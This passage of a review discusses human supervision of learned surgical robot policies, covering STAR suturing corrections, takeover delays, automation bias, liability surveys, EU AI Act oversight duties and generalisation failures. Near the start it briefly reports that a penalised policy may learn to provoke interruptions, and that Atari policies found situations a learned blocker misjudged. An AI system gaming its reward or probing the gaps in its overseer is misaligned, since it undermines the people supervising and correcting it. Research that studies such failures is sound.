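The effect of an interruption depends on how the training algorithm uses it. If an interruption ends the episode, a policy that loses points at every step, like the fat-lifting one, may learn to provoke interruptions unless the penalty for each one is larger than the points it would lose by continuing. If the person takes the controls and shows a better movement, the algorithm can store that movement as a demonstration. The policy then gets an example from a situation it handles badly, and recordings of smooth operations rarely contain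 such examples.

Supervision takes a lot of time. The fat-lifting policy needed 1.6 million movements, which would take someone 44 hours to watch at ten movements per second. Demonstrations can shorten training by giving the policy a reasonable starting point. However, *Human-in-the-loop Embodied Intelligence* (2023) points out that dVRL, the first open-source reinforcement-learning environment for surgical robots, had no interface for a physical input device, which made demonstrations harder to collect.

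A second network can take over some of the supervision. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues had a person spend about four hours overseeing policies as they learned Atari games and blocking disastrous moves. They then trained a network to imitate the person's decisions. The network prevented every disaster when disasters were easy to recognise, but only some when they were more complex, and the policies found situations that it misjudged. Tissue damage is probably one of the harder cases, since a tear can depend on tension that a camera doesn't show.

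### Approving a plan before the robot acts

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) is the best-known example of a robot that operates on soft tissue by following a plan a person has approved. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) used it to sew together the two ends of a cut bowel, first in artificial tissue and then in four live pigs.

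A conventional planner places STAR's stitches, and a conventional controller moves its arm. A neural network detects when the bowel is still between breaths. Because STAR's movements do not come from reinforcement learning, the study provides evidence about supervision but not about learned policies.

The operator starts by asking for a plan. STAR waits for a pause in breathing, maps the surface of the bowel and offers two options. One spaces the stitches evenly, 3 mm apart, and the other adds stitches at the corners, where leaks are harder to prevent. The software also warns of likely collisions between the tool and the tissue. Once the operator chooses a plan, the robot places a stitch and checks whether the tissue has moved. If a marker on the bowel has shifted by more than 3 mm, STAR recommends a new plan. In the pig surgeries, the operator also fine-tuned the robot's initial position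 and approved every firing of the needle.

When a stitch went wrong, the operator shifted the tool through an on-screen interface and had the robot try again.

| | Artificial bowel | Live pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Stitches | 118 | 86 |
| Corrections by the operator | 20 | 29 |
| Stitches placed correctly at the first attempt | 83% | 66% |
| Average size of a correction | 3.1 mm | 3.9 mm |
| Largest correction | 6.0 mm | 8.2 mm |

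Saeidi and colleagues state in their introduction that STAR completes more than 83% of the suturing task autonomously, but that figure comes from the artificial bowel. In the pigs, STAR needed about one correction for every three stitches, and the rate ranged from 17% to 46% across the animals. The average correction was larger than the planned gap between stitches, so many of these errors were too big to ignore. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the extra corrections in pigs to causes including swelling, differences in body size, and tissue that moved or was hard to reach.

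Surgeons also have to reposition needles. In a fifth pig, a surgeon using ordinary keyhole instruments did so 9 times in 21 stitches. The surgeon noticed those mistakes while making them, but STAR relied on its operator to notice its mistakes. Its tool had no sensor to detect whether both layers of bowel were in its jaw, so the operator had to check by eye.

A person watching the stitches can't judge everything that matters about them. A week after surgery, two of the four joins that STAR had sewn in pigs gave way at 0.12 and 0.23 psi. The other two and the surgeon's one join withstood 1.2 psi, the highest pressure tested. With so few animals, the difference could be due to chance.

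Supervision also slowed the operation. STAR took 62 minutes on average, including about 10 for supervision and another 8.5 for planning, while the surgeon took 26.

Having the surgeon approve a stitch before the device fires is still a sensible safeguard, because the needle passes through the tissue in half a second, too fast for anyone to reliably see that the stitch is going wrong and stop it.

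This safeguard is harder to add to a policy that chooses one small movement at a time, because the policy produces no plan for the surgeon to review. Engineers could run the policy in a simulation of the patient and display the predicted path, but the surgeon would be approving a prediction that depends on the tissue model. Alternatively, the surgeon could approve the grasping point chosen by a readable planner such as DEFRAS, though not the policy's path to it.

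### Sharing control

The surgeon and the software can also work at the same time, for example with the surgeon operating the instruments while the software moves the camera. Pescio and colleagues consider camera control a natural place to start because automating it relieves surgeons of routine work without replacing their judgement. They describe systems that keep the instruments in view and smoothly return control of the camera when the surgeon wants it. With a voice-controlled camera on the dVRK, workload and user preference were comparable to those with a human camera operator. After a bad camera movement, the surgeon usually loses the view for a moment, which is much less dangerous than a bad cut.

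When the surgeon and the policy control the same instrument, as in the simulated set-up of Zhang, Handwerker and Varga, their forces add up. If the policy pushes towards a vessel with 2 newtons and the surgeon pulls away with 3, a net force of only 1 newton moves the instrument away. If the surgeon relaxes, the policy's 2 newtons push it towards the vessel. Engineers can cap the policy's force so that the surgeon can always overpower it. The surgeon's hands are already on the controls and can feel the policy pushing, so taking over should be quick. But the surgeon has to keep working throughout, which removes much of the benefit of autonomy.

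SRT-H accepts spoken corrections, which leave the surgeon's hands free but are slower, because even a short instruction takes about a second to say. They are better suited to changing where the robot will grasp than to stopping a slip.

### How quickly a surgeon can take over

A surgeon rescuing a failing policy has to notice the problem, understand it, take the controls and make a corrective movement, and the instrument may keep moving while this happens. Saeidi and colleagues measured how many minutes supervision took, but not how quickly the operator reacted to an error.

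Driving research offers better measurements. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, led by Bo Zhang of the University of Twente, found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to take over from an automated car. In a simulator study published in 2017, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over when there was no emergency, which took them between about 2 and 26 seconds. Drivers busy with another task were slower.

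These times may not apply to surgery. A surgeon who is already watching the tissue might react faster than a driver who is reading. But the surgeon may first have to work out what the robot has grasped, cut or moved, whereas a road looks much the same whoever is driving.

The driving average still allows a rough estimate. The table assumes that a detector raises the alarm one second after the failure begins, close to the average delay of Huang and colleagues' world-model detector. It compares a robot that stops itself at the alarm with one that keeps moving until a surgeon takes over 2.7 seconds later.

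| Instrument speed | Distance if the robot stops itself | Distance if it waits for the surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm/s | 0.5 mm | 1.9 mm |
| 2 mm/s | 2 mm | 7.4 mm |
| 10 mm/s | 10 mm | 37 mm |

With 2 mm between the instrument and a vessel, a robot that relied on the surgeon to intervene could move at no more than about 0.5 mm per second, so a 50 mm cut would take over a minute and a half. STAR's needle would have finished firing more than two seconds before the average driver responded.

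An alarm should therefore stop the robot before alerting the surgeon. Once the instrument is still, the surgeon can usually take ten seconds to look around without putting the patient at risk.

If a vessel is bleeding or the gripper is pulling on tissue that is about to tear, stopping the robot is not enough. The surgeon has to act quickly and needs suitable controls. An interface that shifts a needle by a few millimetres is of little use for stopping a haemorrhage. The team would need a surgeon at a console or beside the patient, with instruments ready.

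### Attention, trust and skill

If no alarm sounds, the surgeon has to notice the failure unaided, and people are poor at watching for rare events. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had observers watch a pointer move around a clock face and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss noticeably more of the jumps after about half an hour. A surgeon supervising a reliable robot also has little to do, although an operation is more interesting to watch than a pointer.

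If a policy fails with probability p and the supervisor catches a share c of the failures, the rate of uncaught failures is

p·(1 − c)

Suppose an early policy fails in one operation out of 10 and an alert surgeon catches 90% of the failures, leaving an uncaught failure in one operation out of 100. A later policy fails in one operation out of 1,000, but the surgeon has grown used to success and catches only half of the failures, leaving an uncaught failure in one operation out of 2,000. The later policy is still 20 times safer, but a manufacturer who assumed that surgeons would still catch 90% would have predicted one in 10,000.

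A supervisor may also look carefully and still defer to the machine. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category in 82% of cases when the suggestion was correct and in 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Supervising a robot is a different task, but approving a suture plan also means judging a machine's suggestion from an image. A supervisor whose robot is right 999 times out of 1,000 gets far fewer reminders that it can be wrong than STAR's operator did.

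Supervisors can also lose the skills they need to take over. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopy. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed to the drop.

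Pilots who rely on automation seem to lose judgement more than handling skill. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their manual control held up fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. If surgery is similar, a surgeon who has mostly supervised for years might still suture competently but be slow to see what has gone wrong. The robot would also hand over mainly the difficult cases, leaving the surgeon few easy ones to practise on. Hospitals could counter this by scheduling some operations without the robot and rehearsing failures in simulation.

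None of these studies measured surgeons supervising an autonomous robot. They do suggest that a manufacturer should test whether surgeons can recover from the robot's failures before counting on this in a safety calculation, preferably late in a long session and with failures the surgeon doesn't expect.

### Who gets the blame

In *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues (2022) asked the public who is responsible when a surgical robot harms a patient. Their iRobotSurgeon survey collected 2,191 complete responses from 78 countries. Respondents read five invented cases and chose the party they considered most responsible.

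| Case | Most common answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon operating remotely through a robot cuts a major vessel | Surgeon | 67.6% |
| A robotic telescope gives the surgeon the wrong location of a vessel | Manufacturer | 69.6% |
| A robot misplaces a spinal screw although the surgeon programmed it correctly | Manufacturer | 63.4% |
| A robot replaces a hip as planned, but the patient's pain gets worse | Surgeon | 45.6% |
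| A robot using a technique it developed for pancreatic cancer cannot manage a complication | Manufacturer | 36.7% |

In the pancreatic case, 33.4% chose the surgeon and 23.3% the hospital. Jamjoom and colleagues conclude that people blame surgeons even for decisions in which the surgeons had no role. They connect this with the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

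The cases support this conclusion only in part. The surgeon in the hip case recommended the replacement, and the surgeon in the pancreatic case referred the patient for the procedure, so both were involved. The spinal case is a better test, because the surgeon had programmed the robot correctly and was supervising when it made the mistake. Only 24% of respondents held that surgeon most responsible. More might have done so if they had been told that the misplaced screw was visible on a screen for three seconds before it entered the bone.

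The sample also does not represent the general public, since Jamjoom and colleagues recruited through social networks and a website that paid respondents a dollar each. Respondents could choose only one party. Of the 811 answers that named "another party", 308 included a comment that nobody was responsible and 166 a comment that responsibility was shared. Offering shared responsibility as an option might have changed the results considerably.

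Some legal rules also shift liability towards doctors. Jamjoom and colleagues point to the learned intermediary doctrine, which limits claims against a manufacturer that has adequately informed the doctor about the risks of its product. A manufacturer might try to use this rule by stating in the manual that the surgeon must supervise the robot at all times. If the robot can cause an injury in half a second, that instruction would make the surgeon responsible for harm they had no means to prevent. Jamjoom and colleagues also cite Hacker and colleagues, who argue that liability law gives developers a reason to make algorithms explainable, because explanations help protect the professionals who use the algorithms.

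### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes manufacturers partly responsible for supervision. Article 14 requires them to design high-risk AI systems that people can oversee effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

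For a surgical robot, "a safe state" may require more than cutting the power. A gripper that opens could release a bleeding vessel, and one that stays closed could tear tissue as the patient breathes. The article doesn't set a maximum takeover time, so a manufacturer would have to show that its own takeover arrangements work.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and the measures for human oversight. The article does not require an explanation of every movement, so a neural network with unreadable weights could comply. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

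These requirements do not yet apply to surgical robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, the starting date is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The previous date was 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

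The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component", one of the terms that determine which systems count as high-risk. An AI system has a safety function if its manufacturer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for automation or convenience. A collision detector clearly has a safety function, but it is less obvious whether a policy that automates suturing does. That policy may still be high-risk, because the Act also covers AI systems that are themselves medical devices and need an outside assessment.

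During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for medical technology into the laws on medical devices, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, preferred parallel requirements under both sets of rules. Taylor Wessing reports that the final compromise kept medical devices under both but allowed the European Commission to limit duplicate requirements.

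A separate reform of the medical device rules could still remove most of these duties before they take effect. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that the Commission has proposed keeping AI medical devices within the scope of the Act but exempting them from its high-risk requirements, with a power to reinstate some of them later. The German Medical Association (2026) states that the proposal would exempt these devices from most of the Act's provisions. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. On the same day, TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

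If the exemption becomes law, the Medical Device Regulation would still require manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error. But it has no counterpart to Article 14, so it would not specifically require them to protect supervisors against automation bias.

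## Where policies fail in new situations

No operation exactly matches a policy's training data, and how much trouble a supervising surgeon should expect depends on what has changed. Some learned policies have succeeded on animals that were not in their training data, but two others failed in 90% of trials after researchers removed a blue drape from the table.

### Four kinds of change

A robot and its surroundings form a loop:

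o = O(s),  a = π(o),  s′ = T(s, a)

Here s is the situation, and the process O turns it into an observation o, such as a camera image. The policy π turns the observation into a movement a, and T describes how the tissue and hardware respond, which gives the next situation s′. Each kind of change affects a different part of the loop.

| What changes | Part of the loop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | O | Blood, smoke, lighting, a new camera |
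| Tissue mechanics | T | Scarred liver, fat that tears easily |
| Anatomy or starting position | The first s | An artery on the other side of the duct |
| Task or instrument | The goal, or the effect of a | Cutting instead of grasping, longer scissors |

A policy can in principle learn to ignore a change that affects only appearance, because the right movement stays the same. When the mechanics change, however, two scenes can look identical but need different movements. Real events often combine several changes. Bleeding alters the image, hides the vessel, and changes the task, because stopping the blood becomes more urgent than the planned cut.

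### From simulation to hardware

Moving a policy from a simulator to a robot changes both the observations (O) and the transition dynamics (T), because simulated images look artificial and simulated tissue responds differently from real tissue. Researchers mainly use two methods to prepare policies for this change.

Domain randomisation varies the simulator during training. If ξ stands for settings such as stiffness, friction and lighting, and J(π, ξ) is the expected reward of policy π under those settings, training looks for

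max over π of E[ J(π, ξ) ]

where E is the average over a range of settings chosen by the designers. The method helps if the real settings fall within that range. If training covers stiffness from 2 to 10 kilopascals, a scarred liver at 20 is still outside it. A wider range covers more patients, but the policy then has to perform well on average across all of them and may handle ordinary tissue less well.

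Domain adaptation instead makes the simulated images look like real ones. In *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation* (2024), Scheikl, Tagliabue and colleagues used it to train a policy that lifts a silicone sheet to uncover a target. They recorded 246 attempts at the task under three kinds of lighting and trained a network to translate simulated images into the style of the real camera. To keep the gripper and the sheet in place, they trained the network to make each patch of the translated image match the same patch of the original more closely than it matches other patches. The policy then trained by reinforcement learning on translated images for ten million steps. On the dVRK, it received ordinary camera images and needed no further training.

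The policy succeeded in 50% of attempts on the robot, compared with 100% in simulation. This was an achievement for a policy that used only images, but the test was narrow. The grasping point, end point and target were the same in training and testing, so the anatomy never changed. The simulator also attached the sheet to the gripper automatically once the gripper was beneath the surface and within 3 mm of the right point, so the policy never had to deal with a slipped grasp in simulation.

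Shahid and colleagues count seven studies that compare simulation with hardware. They report that the change in success rate from simulation to hardware ranges from a gain of 10 percentage points to a loss of 50. Only three of the studies in their tables have success rates for both settings. The table below adds a fourth study, on cutting, which has a success rate only for hardware.

| Task | Method | Simulation | Hardware |
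|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a silicone sheet | Domain adaptation | 100% | 50% |
| Move a point inside soft tissue | Domain randomisation | about 100% | about 73% |
| Steer a guidewire | Domain randomisation | 90% | 100% |
| Cut rope or suture thread | Domain randomisation | not reported | 90–97.5% |

The second row comes from Ou and Tavakoli, the third from Yao and colleagues, and the fourth from Haiderbhai and colleagues. The review's tables don't include the number of trials behind these percentages, so the guidewire policy's better result on hardware could be due to a single trial in ten. Its average position error was also slightly smaller on hardware, at 2.9 mm compared with 3.5 mm in simulation. One table gives both success rates for Ou and Tavakoli's study, but another lists the simulated result as not reported.

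Shahid and colleagues suggest that domain randomisation narrows the gap and that soft tissue widens it. Both are plausible. The two policies that handled soft material lost the most performance, but the one with the larger loss was also the only one that relied on image translation, and there are too few studies to separate these causes. Haiderbhai and colleagues' high success rate is also weak evidence about soft tissue, because rope doesn't bleed or swell. Even with rope, they name two main difficulties: the tool hiding the rope from the camera, and positioning the tool precisely as the scene's appearance changes.

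Designers can also protect a policy from some changes through their choice of inputs. *Autonomous countertraction for secure field of view in laparoscopic surgery* (Iyama, Takahashi and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy trained to stretch a membrane flat and turn it towards the camera, as an assistant does before a surgeon cuts. The policy receives the positions of points on the tissue surface instead of an image, so colour and lighting can't affect it directly. All positions are relative to the camera, so turning the robot's base without moving the camera or the tissue doesn't change the policy's inputs.

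In tests on an artificial membrane, the surface became flatter in all 30 conditions and faced the camera better in 28 (93.3%), the same share as in simulation. But the remaining angle averaged 17°, with a standard deviation of 20°, so some attempts ended far from the goal. The camera could find the surface points only because the researchers had put a ten-by-ten grid of markers on the membrane, which a surgeon could hardly do inside an abdomen.

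### When the scene looks different

In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a change of appearance on its own. They taught a low-cost robot arm to grasp the loose end of a suture thread, as an assistant does after every stitch, using 160 demonstrations recorded on a silicone pad surrounded by a blue surgical drape. They trained four imitation policies and tested each 20 times with the drape and 20 times without it, which left the table and other equipment visible.

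| Policy | Success with drape | Success without drape | Most common failure without drape |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 50% | 10% | Wrong depth (70% of trials) |
| Diffusion Policy | 65% | 10% | No coherent attempt (90%) |
| SmolVLA | 65% | 40% | Wrong depth (55%) |
| π₀ | 75% | 50% | Wrong depth (40%) |

The thread and the pad had not changed. ACT may have learned to estimate depth from the background, which would explain why it misjudged the distance once the drape was gone. Diffusion Policy mostly made no recognisable attempt.

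SmolVLA and π₀ include a vision-language network that had already trained on large collections of images and text, and Wang and colleagues left it unchanged. They think this made the two policies more robust, but they don't credit the network alone because the policies also differ in other ways, such as size and training data. π₀ is about 70 times the size of ACT and had already trained on data from many robots. With only 20 trials each, SmolVLA and π₀ may have had fewer successes partly by chance, but Diffusion Policy's fall from 13 successes to two is too large for chance to explain.

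A new camera can cause similar problems. In the rabbit operations by Yee and colleagues, an unfamiliar endoscope disabled the network that recognised the phase of surgery but not the policy that moved the instruments.

### What more data changes

Wang and colleagues tested whether more demonstrations would reduce these failures by training each policy on between 32 and 160 of them. With few demonstrations, Diffusion Policy made no coherent attempt in 25–30% of trials. With all 160, this failure disappeared under the familiar conditions, but errors in depth still occurred in 20–35% of all trials, depending on the policy. Wang and colleagues think the cameras don't show the depth of a thin, pale thread clearly enough. If so, a depth-sensing camera would help more than further demonstrations.

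This fits the results of retraining the policies with a single camera. Without the side camera, depth errors rose to 40–65% of trials. Without the camera on the arm, 30–45% of trials failed because the gripper went too far to one side.

More training data can also make a policy worse in new scenes if it all comes from the same setting. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained three kinds of imitation policy to pick up a needle with a da Vinci robot. The training started with demonstrations on an artificial suture pad, then added either more of these demonstrations or clips from surgical videos. Each percentage in the table pools 60 trials across the three kinds of policy.

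| Training data | Suture pad | Pig liver and gallbladder | Chicken with fake blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 demonstrations on the pad | 80% | 18% | 10% |
| 1,000 demonstrations on the pad | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| 500 demonstrations and 500 video clips | 73% | 42% | 20% |
| Same, with the clips' movements set to zero | 72% | 18% | 15% |

Doubling the number of demonstrations on the pad slightly improved results there but cut the success rate on pig tissue by more than half. The extra training probably made the policies rely more on the pad's appearance.

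Surgical videos show real tissue but don't record how the robot moved, so Chen and colleagues estimated the movements. Their software places a 3D model of the instrument in each frame and adjusts it until its outline matches the picture. The estimated positions were off by an average of 6 mm for the needle driver and almost 10 mm for the scissors. These errors are large for surgery, but the policies learn from the change between one frame and the next, so a constant error cancels out.

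The last row of the table shows what happened when zeros replaced these estimated movements. Success on pig tissue fell back to 18%, from which Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing varied tissue is not enough. But if training treated the zeros like any other label, the policies would have learned to stay still in front of real tissue, and the comparison would understate the value of the images.

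The second task was to cut one of the two tubes attached to the gallbladder, between clips already in place. Each percentage again combines 60 trials.

| Training data | Artificial gallbladder | Normal pig gallbladder | Unusual pig gallbladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 demonstrations on the artificial organ | 70% | 12% | 17% |
| Same, with 700 video clips | 73% | 53% | 40% |

In the unusual organs, the duct and the artery had swapped places or were not fully separated from the surrounding tissue. The videos more than doubled success on these organs despite the change in anatomy. The result for normal organs is less surprising, because the clips for this task came from recordings of operations on pig gallbladders outside the body, so the policies had seen very similar scenes.

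Even with the videos, the policies failed in 60% of trials on unusual anatomy. Approaching the wrong tube was a frequent mistake on pig tissue without the videos, and it still happened with them, though less often. Both errors count equally as failures in a success rate, but cutting the wrong tube can cause a patient major injury, while failing to pick up a needle usually only causes a delay.

Another method uses video without estimating any movements. In *Surgical WAM*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the next images in surgical videos. They then trained it on 10,000 simulated demonstrations to predict the images and the robot's movements together. The average success rate on four simulated tasks was 77.8%, compared with 63.5% for the same network trained without the surgical videos.

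The videos seem to have sped up learning more than they raised the best achievable success rate. When Bao and colleagues varied the length of the second training stage, the network with video training peaked at 86% success after 80,000 steps, while the network without it reached 79% after 160,000. With 100 test episodes, that difference in success could be due to chance. The video-trained network's success rate also fell from 86% to 34% after another 40,000 steps, which they attribute to overfitting. Developers would therefore have to know when to stop training. All these success rates come from the simulator used in training, so they don't show whether the method helps with real tissue or a changed scene.

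### How errors add up in a long procedure

If a procedure has 17 independent steps that each succeed 97% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is

0.97¹⁷ = 60%

To complete 95% of procedures, each step would have to succeed 99.7% of the time.

Real steps are not independent, and this often makes failure more likely. A needle held at a slightly wrong angle still counts as a successful grasp, but it makes the next step harder. The policy may then reach a position that appears in no demonstration, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε at each movement and never recovers from its first error. Over T movements, it makes about εT²/2 wrong movements on average. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is about 5, compared with εT = 0.1 for a policy that recovers immediately.

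In *SurgicAI*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in a suturing simulator. They divided a stitch into five stages: grasping the needle, placing it at the entry point, pushing it through, handing it to the other arm and pulling it out. They compared a single policy for the whole stitch with a hierarchical design, in which each stage had its own policy and an upper policy chose which to run next. Both designs combined reinforcement learning with expert demonstrations, and each result comes from 100 attempts.

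| Completed up to and including | Single policy | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Placing | 64% | 88% |
| Pushing through | 40% | 72% |
| Handing over | 24% | 60% |
| Pulling out | 15% | 52% |

At each stage after placing the needle, the single policy failed in almost 40% of the attempts that had got that far, compared with 13–18% for the hierarchical design. Without demonstrations, a single policy never managed to place the needle.

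Dividing the task into stages didn't remove the problem. Each of the five policies succeeded at least 90% of the time when tested on its own stage. Given their individual success rates, about 80% of complete stitches should have worked, but only 52% did. Wu and colleagues had trained each policy from a range of starting positions meant to cover the ways the previous stage could end. The difference suggests that some stages still ended in positions that made the next one harder.

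These policies also received the exact positions of the needle and the holes from the simulator. When Wu and colleagues trained imitation policies on camera images instead, the best success rates were 35% for grasping and 40% for placing, so a complete stitch from images would rarely succeed.

Shorter sequences show the same pattern on hardware. In Wang and colleagues' trial with a surgeon, π₀ took the thread correctly after 23 of 25 stitches, or 92%. Each round required five correct stitches in a row, and only three of the five rounds (60%) succeeded, close to the 66% expected if each stitch independently had a 92% chance of success. π₀ did better here than in the tests without a surgeon because the surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, help that an autonomous robot would not have.

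### Clipping and cutting on eight pig gallbladders

A robot that can repair its mistakes doesn't need to perform each step almost perfectly on the first try. Suppose each of 17 steps goes wrong 3% of the time, but the robot notices and repairs four out of five errors. Each step then succeeds 99.4% of the time, and the whole procedure succeeds 90% of the time instead of 60%.

Kim and colleagues write that they would rather build a system that recovers from small mistakes than try to prevent every one, and their imitation-learning system SRT-H uses this approach. SRT-H clips and cuts the gallbladder's duct and artery, a phase of the surgery that the dataset *ImitateCholec* divides into 17 tasks.

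At each decision, the upper network produces an instruction for the current task, a possible correction and a yes-or-no signal called the correction flag. The lower network receives the correction if the flag is on and the task instruction if it is off, so it can't continue the task and correct the robot's position at the same time.

In some training demonstrations, the operator performs a task normally, and in others the operator deliberately misses a grasp or misaligns the grippers, then shows how to recover. The dataset has more than 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours in all, from 34 pig gallbladders. Each task was recorded about 30 times on each gallbladder, so the system had many examples of each movement but only 34 of the anatomy.

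Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders that were not in the training data, and it completed the phase on all eight without human help. That result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%. The recordings also show SRT-H correcting errors that could otherwise ruin all the following steps. In one, the clip applier closes in on both tubes at once, and the upper network redirects it to one. In others, the applier overshoots, or the gripper misses the gallbladder and tries again.

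To find out which parts of the design mattered, Kim and colleagues tested separate versions without corrective instructions, without the wrist cameras and without a final round of training in which people corrected the upper network's instructions while the robot was running. A fourth version replaced both levels with a single network. Shahid and colleagues report a success rate of 33.3% for the single network. That rate could come from as few as three attempts, so it supports the two-level design but doesn't show how much the design helps.

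In another recording, the researchers used red dye to imitate blood, which the training images didn't include, and the system still performed well. The dye tested only whether the system could handle the appearance of blood. Real blood also keeps flowing, collects where the surgeon is working, and requires someone to find and close its source.

In The Robot Report, Axel Krieger, whose laboratory built both SRT-H and the suturing robot STAR, compares SRT-H to a robot that can "navigate any road, in any condition". His contrast with STAR, which needed specially marked tissue, is fair. But the eight gallbladders SRT-H was tested on came from the same species as the training organs, and none was in a living animal. *SurgVIL*, a later study from the same laboratory, reported a 40% success rate on unusual gallbladders, which also suggests that some cases are much harder than others, though it tested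 different policies.

An organ outside the body doesn't bleed, move with breathing or have blood pressure, and its tissue becomes stiffer or softer after death. STAR was less accurate in live pigs than on artificial bowel, which gives some idea of how much harder it can be to operate on living tissue. SRT-H also starts with clipping, so it skips the dissection that exposes the duct and the artery. Surgeons have to identify both structures during that dissection, and inflammation or scarring can make them hard to tell apart.

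A robot can recover from a missed grasp by moving back, but it can't undo a cut. If each procedure includes two cuts and 1% of cuts hit the wrong place, about 2% of procedures contain an error that no later instruction can repair. Irreversible steps like cutting therefore need approval or a motion limit beforehand.

### New tasks and instruments

Researchers use "multi-task" for different abilities: performing many tasks a policy was trained on, moving from simulation to hardware without retraining, and carrying out a task it was never trained on. Success at the first two is weak evidence that a policy can do the third.

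In 2025, Long and colleagues reported one of the broadest systems so far. According to Shahid and colleagues, it learned several training exercises and assistant tasks in keyhole surgery, ran on different laparoscopic platforms and worked in live animals. Software converts the camera image into a description of the scene, and the robot uses the camera to keep correcting its aim. This description can be similar in simulation and reality, which helps the policies transfer without retraining. Shahid and colleagues list no success rates for the system in either setting, so their review shows that transfer is possible but not how often it fails.

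General-purpose robot policies, already trained on many robots and objects, are another option, but so far that training has transferred poorly to precise surgical tasks. Bao and colleagues trained π₀.₅, a successor to π₀, on the same 10,000 simulated demonstrations as their own network. It picked up a needle in 8% of attempts and averaged 22% success over the four tasks. In the *SurgVIL* experiments, π₀ also did worse than a policy previously trained on surgical robots. Yet π₀ was the best of Wang and colleagues' four policies at taking a thread. General training may help a policy recognise a changed scene without making its movements precise enough to handle a needle.

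Even a small change of equipment can require new training. Iyama and colleagues trained their first policy to control two forceps, but their robot could move only one, so they had to train a new policy with the other held still. Shahid and colleagues found fewer than five studies that address transfer from the dVRK to newer da Vinci robots. Cables drive the dVRK's arms, but they stretch and stick, so the instrument can overshoot by 2–3 mm. A policy that learns to compensate for this on one robot can miss by 2–3 mm on another with tighter cables.

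### Why a proof for one scene may not protect the next patient

These problems can remain even after formal verification. It covers every input in a range, but the designers choose that range with a particular scene in mind. Suppose the surface of a bone lies at x = 0 in the simulated patient, and the engineers prove that the policy never moves the tip towards that surface when it is between 0 and 5 mm away. In the next patient, the bone reaches x = 8 mm. At x = 8.5 mm, one half-millimetre step is enough to touch the bone, and the proof, though still correct, does not cover that position.

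In general, a safety property forbids a movement for a fixed set of inputs. Proving that a policy satisfies the property protects a patient from that movement only if the set includes every input for which the movement would harm that patient. Those inputs depend on the anatomy, the tissue and the instrument, but the set is the same for every patient.

The engineers could extend the protected range to 15 mm so that it covers both patients. But if the first patient's tumour is 10 mm from the bone, the policy could no longer approach it from that side. They could instead measure x from each patient's own bone. The proof would then apply to each patient as long as the other inputs stay within their verified ranges, but it would depend on a scan and accurate tracking.

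Soft tissue makes this harder because D changes during the operation. Scheikl and colleagues' simulator counts a collision when the gripper enters a box around the sheet's original, flat position. This is reasonable before the grasp, but once the gripper has lifted the sheet, a rule based on the same box would keep the instrument out of empty space and let it press on the raised fold.

A policy proven to stay within position limits can still apply too much force if the tissue's mechanics change. Suppose a verified policy never lifts tissue by more than 30 mm. If the tissue pulls back with 10 newtons per metre, the force is at most 0.3 newtons. In a patient whose scar tissue is four times as stiff, the same lift produces 1.2 newtons. Limits taken from a simulator can be even less suitable. Iyama and colleagues penalised stretching only when two points on the membrane were six times as far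 apart as at the start. Their simulated sheet could stretch that far, but a real mesentery, the membrane that holds the bowel, would tear long before.

When the task changes, the safety rule may be wrong. A robot holding tissue aside should never close its jaws on an artery, but a robot applying clips has to. Before relying on a proof, a hospital would therefore have to check that it covers the same task and that the patient's measurements fall within the verified ranges. A scan can show where the bone is but seldom how firmly a scar holds the tissue, which may become clear only when the robot pulls on it.
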